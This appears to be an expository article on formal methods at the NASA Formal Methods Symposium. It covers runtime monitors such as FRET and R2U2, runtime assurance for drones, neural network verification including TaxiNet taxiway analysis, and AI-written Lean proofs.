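A monitor can only check what has already happened, but the formula ◇[0,5] *returning* refers to the next five seconds. FRET therefore also generates a version of each requirement that refers only to the past. For the rover, the monitor raises an alarm if the rule was triggered exactly five seconds ago and the rover hasn't been returning at any point since. A program can do this with one counter that starts when the rule applies and the rover isn't returning, resets when the rover turns back, and sets off the alarm when it reaches five. The crossing and level readings need the same counter and differ only in what starts it.

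*Monitoring ROS2* describes a workflow that generates this counter automatically. FRET exports the past-time formula with the names and types of its variables. A NASA tool called Ogma turns these into a specification for Copilot, which generates a monitor that runs alongside the robot's own software in ROS 2, a widely used robotics framework. *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (2020) describes an earlier project, then still in progress, to do the same for ICAROUS, an autonomous flight system for drones. The project aimed to keep the translation and integration in the background so that users would deal only with the requirements.

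R2U2 is another monitor, built for computers with little memory or processing power. It uses mission-time linear temporal logic, in which every operator has a finite time limit. These limits let engineers work out how much memory the monitor will need before a spacecraft launches. For example, if no formula covers more than five seconds, the monitor never needs more than a few seconds of history. If a requirement has no deadline, engineers must add one, such as the length of the mission, before they can write it in this logic.

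R2U2's documentation describes a compiler that turns formulas into simple instructions a small computer can run. The compiler breaks each formula into a tree of smaller formulas and keeps a single copy of any that repeat, so fifty requirements that all mention a low battery can share one check. R2U2 then runs the list of instructions at each time step. Aurandt and co-authors reduced memory use further by encoding only some of the logical operators directly and building the rest from them. For example, "eventually within five seconds" means the same as "not always false for five seconds", so a monitor needs only one of the two operators. They also wrote a version in Rust, a programming language that prevents many of the memory errors possible in C.

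At NFM 2026, *From Natural Language Requirements to Runtime Monitors for Resource-Constrained Systems* combined FRET with R2U2. The *Schedule* lists Alexis Aurandt as first author, alongside Andreas Katis and Mavridou from the FRET team, and Rozier, who had called specification the field's biggest bottleneck. The tools complement each other because R2U2's users otherwise have to write temporal logic, and can easily write the crossing reading when they mean the level one. FRET's users need a way to run their requirements as monitors on flight computers, which may have little spare capacity.

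NASA plans to use R2U2 on Gateway, a space station designed to orbit the Moon and run for long periods without a crew. The Vehicle System Manager is at the top of Gateway's control software and, according to *Formal Guarantees for Autonomous Operation of Human Spacecraft*, handles the mission, faults and resources for the whole vehicle. Its designers gave it contracts, each with an assumption about what a component receives and a guarantee about what the component does in return. If a guarantee fails while its assumption holds, the component is at fault, but if the assumption fails, the problem started elsewhere. According to *Trustworthy Autonomy for Gateway Vehicle System Manager*, R2U2 checks these contracts while the software runs, and the manager responds to the results.

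Engineers can use the same contracts before flight. NASA's 2026 slides describe a simulation that produces a list of events from each run, which R2U2 checks against the contracts. The events come at irregular times and R2U2 expects regular steps, so the R2U2 team at Iowa State University wrote a converter and proved it correct. In an abstract in CONFEST 2026's *Invited Speakers FMICS*, Julia Badger of Johnson explains that the extra effort is needed because spacecraft teams usually test only planned uses and a limited number of unusual cases, which isn't enough for software distributed over many controllers that act on their own. Badger also expected to use model checking during operations to learn how the station would respond to commands from the ground. These were still plans, so they show what NASA engineers wanted from the methods more than how well the methods work in orbit.

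### Runtime assurance

In runtime assurance, a monitor switches control from an untrusted component to a simpler trusted one when a safety limit is near, without needing a person to respond to an alarm. The untrusted component can be a neural network or any other program too complicated to verify, because the safety argument doesn't depend on it behaving well. In *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (2023), Brat and Pai of Ames made preliminary recommendations for using runtime assurance in aviation. At NFM 2024, Tanner Slagel of Langley and four NASA co-authors presented a formal framework for verifying it.

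A simple case shows what a proof about the switch has to establish. A drone flies towards a wall under the control of an untrusted program, and the trusted backup does nothing except brake. Let *d* be the distance to the wall, *v* the speed, *b* the braking rate, *a* the greatest acceleration the motors can produce, and *T* the time between the monitor's checks. The monitor switches to the backup when

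d ≤ vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)² / 2b

The first two terms give the furthest the drone can travel before the next check if the untrusted program accelerates as hard as it can. The last term is the distance it would then need to stop. At 10 metres per second, with braking of 5 m/s², acceleration of up to 2 m/s² and a check every half second, the monitor switches at 17.35 metres. Braking immediately would take 10 metres, and the other 7.35 allow for the worst the untrusted program could do before the next check.

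The proof goes check by check. Suppose that at one check the drone has enough room to stop. If its distance from the wall is above the limit, it will still have enough room at the next check, even after the worst possible half second. Otherwise, the backup brakes immediately, and the drone stops before the wall. So if the drone starts with enough room, it never hits the wall, whatever the untrusted program does.

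The proof also assumes that the sensor reports the true distance, the monitor runs on time, the switch works, the brakes deliver 5 m/s² even in a tailwind, and the obstacle is stationary. The backup must also bring the vehicle to a safe state. Stopping is safe for a drone that can hover, but not for an aeroplane in flight. Engineers have to support these assumptions with tests and measurements, and they can add a margin where they are unsure. If the margin is too large, the backup takes over so often that the main program is rarely in control.

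### Models, requirements and the world

The main objection to all these methods is that a proof holds only for the model and requirements as written. A perfect proof of the crossing reading would not have saved the rover. The reviewers of SIFT had already raised this objection when they complained about faulty axioms.

Luckcuck responds that formal methods belong alongside other techniques, which have the same problem. Anyone who writes a simulation or a test also has to decide what to leave out and what to look for, and Luckcuck thinks this takes about as much skill as building a formal model. A crude model can still be useful. Luckcuck cites a study in which all but one of the 33 bugs found in a robot's field test could be reproduced in a low-fidelity simulation. Monitors also help, because they observe the real system and can show where the designers' model was wrong.

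This is a good answer to the complaint about models, but it is less convincing on requirements. People had already found the 33 bugs in the field, so the study shows that a rough simulation can reproduce known failures, which is easier than predicting new ones. And a monitor made from an incomplete requirement has the same gap. If nobody thought to write a rule about abandoning the return, neither the proof nor the monitor will detect it when the rover does so. FRET helps by making people choose between readings of a requirement, but it can't supply requirements that nobody considered.

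### What researchers use

*Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) surveys research published from 2007 to 2024. It covers 181 relevant papers selected from 20,764 search results.

| Approach | Papers |
|---|---|
| Model checking | 130 |
| Runtime verification | 24 |
| Theorem proving | 18 |
| Generating plans from specifications | 17 |
| Generating controllers from specifications | 15 |
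| Specification alone | 6 |

Azaiez and colleagues counted 31 papers (17%) that combined different methods, compared with 13% in an earlier survey that ended in 2018. Runtime verification grew substantially from 2013. They suggest this was because the technology needed time to mature and robots were moving into harder environments, where checking a design in advance is not enough.

The counts probably exaggerate the lead of model checking over methods that the survey didn't search for by name. The search terms included model checking, runtime verification and theorem proving, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have skewed the results. The survey is also a better guide to what roboticists publish than to what people present at NFM, because it left out the database of Springer, the symposium's publisher. An NFM paper could be included only if it appeared in Google Scholar, where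 the researchers' software limited them to 999 results.

Only 31 of the 181 papers applied formal methods to a robot with a learned component, and no year had more than six. The number had been rising since 2018. Researchers used mostly the same mix of methods on these robots as on the others, but they more often generated controllers from specifications.

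## Neural networks and language models on the programme, 2016 to 2026

### AI in the calls and programmes

The organisers of the 2016 NASA Formal Methods Symposium included "safety-critical artificial intelligence systems" in a long list of applications they wanted papers on, between autonomous systems and cyber-physical systems. Three of the organisers, Michael Lowry, Johann Schumann and Oksana Tkachuk, worked at Ames.

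Mavridou's *Call for Participation* (2020) announced an AI Safety Workshop that would take up the first day of the 2020 symposium, May 11, with twelve speakers from Stanford, DeepMind, GE Research and elsewhere. The topics included proofs about neural networks, safer ways to train them, and ways to detect inputs unlike the training data (NASA Formal Methods Symposium, *NFM Workshop on AI Safety*, 2020).

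The NFM 2026 call specifically invited papers on using language models in verification and on formal reasoning about their output. The organisers also let authors use AI to write text and code. They asked authors to check the text for errors, and encouraged them to disclose their use of coding assistants because other researchers might find it interesting.

The accepted papers changed less than the calls for papers did. The table below draws on the contents list in dblp's *12th NFM 2020*, the list of accepted papers in Slagel's *Call for Participation* (2025), and the 2026 *Schedule*. A paper counts as about learned components if its title or session heading refers to neural networks, learning-enabled systems or control by AI.

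| Edition | Papers | Learned components | Language models or neuro-symbolic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 25 | 4 | 0 |
| 2025 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| 2026 | 25 | 4 | 2 |

Paper titles are a rough guide to which papers involve AI, especially for 2025, where the list has no session headings and a paper on "intelligent robotic control software" may well involve a learned component. Three editions are also too few to establish a trend. But AI was clearly more prominent in the 2026 keynotes than in the papers, since three of the six keynote speakers talked about AI-written proofs or the software that checks them.

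### Proofs about neural networks

A neural network computes its answer in layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights learned in training and adds up the results. In many networks it then replaces a negative total with zero. This is all arithmetic, so in principle a proof can cover it. Deciding what to prove is harder. Engineers use a network to recognise a runway because nobody can define a picture of a runway in terms of pixel values.

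Researchers therefore often prove local robustness, which means that no change of input smaller than a set size changes the answer. For a network *f*, an input x₀ and a limit ε, this says

for every x with |x − x₀| ≤ ε, f(x) = f(x₀)

For a picture, ε is usually the most that any one pixel may change. A proof covers every picture altered within that limit, including those that testing would miss.

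The simplest method follows ranges of values through the network. Suppose a tiny network reports an obstacle whenever y is positive, where

y = max(0, a − b) − 0.05

The input is a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, and each may change by up to 0.1, so a lies in [0.4, 0.6] and b in [0.1, 0.3]. The difference a − b is at least 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and at most 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Taking the maximum with zero changes nothing, because the whole range is positive. Subtracting 0.05 puts y in [0.05, 0.45]. Because y is always positive, the network reports an obstacle for all of these inputs.

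In larger networks, the ranges become too wide to prove anything. Suppose one neuron computes p = max(0, a), another computes q = max(0, a − 0.1), and the output is p − q. For any a between 0.4 and 0.6, the output is exactly 0.1. But the range for p is [0.4, 0.6] and the range for q is [0.3, 0.5], so the method puts p − q in [−0.1, 0.3] and can't rule out a negative output. This happens because the method treats p and q as independent, although they rise and fall together. Each further layer can widen the ranges more.

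One remedy is to split the input range into pieces. With four pieces of width 0.05, the method shows that p − q is at least 0.05 on each, which completes the proof. But a picture has thousands of pixels, and splitting the range of each one brings back the state explosion problem. Better tools also track formulas, so they can subtract a − 0.1 from a and get exactly 0.1. They still have to split cases for neurons whose totals could be positive or negative.

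*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that α,β-CROWN won. This tool combines formulas with case splitting and runs on graphics processors. The organisers gave each tool 10 points for a correct result and took away 150 for a wrong one, since a false proof is much worse than no answer. They still call neural network verification an open problem. *ROSAR* (2024), a paper on sonar images, notes that the problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in every case, and that exact verification of full-size object detectors is usually infeasible.

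*From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) describes trials of a network that locates particular points on an object in a picture. In one set of trials, with the most generous limit on its error, the network passed tests on all 200 pictures, and the verifier proved it robust on 199. With the strictest limit, it passed on 86 of 97 pictures, but the verifier proved it robust on only 10, leaving 76 with neither a failure nor a proof. The researchers attributed the drop in proofs to the looseness of the ranges.

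Even a complete proof of robustness doesn't show that a system is safe. A network that answers "runway clear" to every picture is robust, but wrong whenever the runway is blocked. The proof also covers only small changes to chosen pictures, so proofs about a thousand sunny pictures don't cover fog. Engineers also have to decide how stable and accurate the network must be. *VerifIoU* (2024) proves properties of a runway detector but leaves open how far from the runway the detector should be stable, and how accurate it should be there. In a moving vehicle, one wrong answer may do no harm because the next picture corrects it, but several in a row may cause a crash.

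### TaxiNet

Researchers at Ames and their partners analysed the whole moving vehicle. Boeing was developing an experimental system that used a camera to steer an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. The system's 24-layer network, TaxiNet, estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to the line from each picture. A controller determines from these estimates whether to turn, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes another picture.

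Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, replaced the camera and the network with a table of probabilities. Boeing gave them 11,108 pictures with the aircraft's true position and heading. They divided positions into five bands, covering 8 metres on either side of the line, and headings into three bands, covering 35 degrees either way. Then they counted how often the network put a picture in each band. These were the results for heading:

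| True heading | Pictures | Network says straight | Says left | Says right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

With this table, the whole loop becomes a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current state and chance. PRISM, a model checker for such systems, calculates the probability that the aircraft goes more than 8 metres from the line or turns more than 35 degrees from it within a given number of steps.

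The first two steps can be followed by hand. The aircraft starts on the line, heading straight. The network has a 30.4% chance of reporting that it points left, in which case the controller usually turns it right, so it actually points right. If the network then reports that the aircraft points left again and is on the line, the controller turns it further right and it exceeds the 35-degree limit. Multiplying out the probabilities in the published model gives about a 1% chance of exceeding the limit within two steps.

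PRISM can do the same for 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second. The table's size depends on the number of bands, not the size of the network, so a much larger network would be no harder to analyse.

The team also added a guard that looks for patterns of neuron values that tend to accompany bad estimates. If a picture produces one of these patterns, the system discards it and takes another, and after too many failures in a row it stops. About 82% of the pictures passed. On those, accuracy for heading rose from 70% to 76%, and PRISM calculated lower probabilities of error for the whole loop. The team also found that the system would very rarely have to stop, but this is probably optimistic because the model treats each new picture as independent, and two pictures taken a moment apart in the same glare would probably both fail.

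PRISM's calculation from the table is exact, but the table is only an estimate. Păsăreanu and colleagues tried to calculate how far sampling error could change the result, but could not get past four steps within a two-hour limit. They also assumed that the pictures were representative and that conditions would not change.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the second assumption matters. The team, which included three of the same researchers, divided the pictures into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet got the heading right on 91% of the bright pictures and 54% of the dark ones. They then made a separate table for each group and calculated the chance of an error over 40 steps, assuming the aircraft had at least a 90% chance of starting on the line and heading straight.

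| First 20 steps | Last 20 steps | Worst-case chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| All pictures together | All pictures together | 30.7% |

The single table gives a figure about ten times too high for daylight and far too low for darkness. Watson and colleagues advise treating the probabilities themselves with caution because their model of the aircraft is very simple. The difference between daylight and darkness is more reliable because it follows from a large difference in the network's measured accuracy.

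They also proved a rule for cases where nobody knows how the lighting will change. Suppose the chance of error in any stretch of 20 steps is at most ε, and each stretch that ends without an error leaves the aircraft in a state that meets the same starting condition. Then the chance of an error over k stretches is at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

In bright light the rule uses ε = 0.01, which gives at most 9.6% over ten stretches. For an arbitrary mix of bright and dark it uses ε = 0.306, and the limit reaches 84% after only five stretches, which is almost no guarantee. Runtime assurance would not automatically solve the problem, because a monitor also needs the aircraft's position and, without another sensor, has to get it from the network.

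### Object detection at NFM 2026

The 2026 session on neural networks opened with a paper on object detection by Avraham Raviv, Yizhak Elboher and six co-authors. An earlier version, *Formal Verification of Deep Neural Networks for Object Detection* (Elboher, Raviv and colleagues, 2024), explains the method. An object detector has to draw a box around an object as well as name it. A box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover, is greater than a threshold τ.

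Most verifiers can't handle this division, because both areas depend on the network's output. The team therefore rewrote the condition as

shared area − τ × total area > 0

and added layers to the network that compute the left-hand side. α,β-CROWN then has to show only that one number stays positive. For example, suppose the true box is 10 by 10 pixels and the predicted box is the same size but 2 pixels to the right. They share 80 pixels and cover 120, so with τ = 0.5 the result is 80 − 60 = 20, and the detection counts. If the predicted box is 4 pixels to the right, the result is 60 − 70 = −10, and the detector has missed.

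The team tested the verifier on detectors for handwritten digits, traffic signs and runways. It found small changes to pictures that made the detectors miss or mislabel objects, and it settled significantly more cases than a method based on ranges alone. However, the networks were small, with only five or six layers, and each picture contained a single object. The runway detector was weak even on unaltered pictures, where its average overlap was 0.52, barely above the 0.5 that the team's examples required.

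Detectors in practical use propose many boxes and then discard duplicates, a step that Elboher and colleagues left for later. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, include this step for YOLO, a widely used family of detectors. They estimate the network's outputs under random disturbances, so their guarantee is a probability and doesn't cover every possible change. The TaxiNet researchers accepted a similar limitation, which for now seems necessary for analysing networks of realistic size.

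### AI that writes proofs

AI can also write proofs that ordinary software then checks. Much of this work uses Lean, a programming language and proof checker. Finding a proof can take years, but a computer can reliably check one by comparing each step with fixed rules. If a language model makes a mistake in a proof, Lean rejects the proof and the model can try again. An unreliable model is therefore much less dangerous here than in TaxiNet, where a wrong estimate goes straight to the controller.

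Tudor Achim, who gave the opening keynote in 2026, runs Harmonic, a company whose AI model, Aristotle, reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. NFM 2026's *Keynote Speakers* says Harmonic's approach "eliminates hallucinations". The claim is fair for the steps of a proof, but a person or program still has to translate the original question into Lean. If the translation is wrong, Lean will still accept a correct proof of the mistranslated statement.

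AI-written proofs have since gone far beyond competition problems. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) describes a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. OpenAI's AI produced the refutation, and the company released it that month with a machine-checked Lean proof.

Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, spoke about how AI research teams increasingly use it in mathematics, and how it can be used for software. In Lean, a programmer can write a program and prove things about it in the same language, without building a separate model by hand, as was done for the Remote Agent. But most software isn't written in Lean. Clark Barrett of Stanford, who also spoke at the 2020 workshop, presented CSLib, a project to build a platform in Lean for verifying real-world code. In Barrett's example, AI helps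 to write the code and its specification. Other tools then turn these into logical statements that must all be true for the code to meet the specification, and automatic solvers and AI prove the statements in Lean.

### The 2026 panel

The symposium closed with a NASA panel titled "Will AI make formal methods relevant or irrelevant?"

The main argument for "relevant" is that if AI can do much of the experts' work, many more projects can afford proofs. They will also need them more, because language models can write code faster than people can review it. Much existing code also needs checking. Rahul Kumar of Amazon Web Services told the symposium about a 15-month project on the standard library of Rust, which every Rust program relies on. A tool generated 15,607 checks, and the project verified that 10,249 functions, 37.3% of those in the library's two main parts, were free of undefined behaviour,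 a kind of error after which a program may do anything.

AI may become so good at finding bugs by reading and testing code that a proof adds little. Formal methods may also establish little about the systems people worry about most. Hadas Kress-Gazit of Cornell, a keynote speaker, noted that robots are already difficult to model and that controlling them with data and generative AI makes them even harder to verify. The TaxiNet work supports this concern, since its results depended more on which pictures the researchers used than on the model checking.

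For ordinary software, "relevant" seems the better answer, but the specification matters more when proofs are easy to produce. Suppose someone asks an AI for a sorting program, and the specification requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and Lean would accept the proof. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. A missing requirement like this is easy to spot for sorting, but much harder for an autopilot. The Rust project avoided much of this difficulty because "no undefined behaviour" means the same thing for every function, so nobody had to write down what each one was supposed to do.

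Using AI to write specifications, as in Barrett's example, saves more work but adds a risk. The AI may make the same mistake about what the user wants in both the code and the specification, and the proof will still succeed. Someone who knows what the system is for still has to read the specification. Tools such as FRET make this easier, but it can be slow even for experts, as the SIFT reviewers found.
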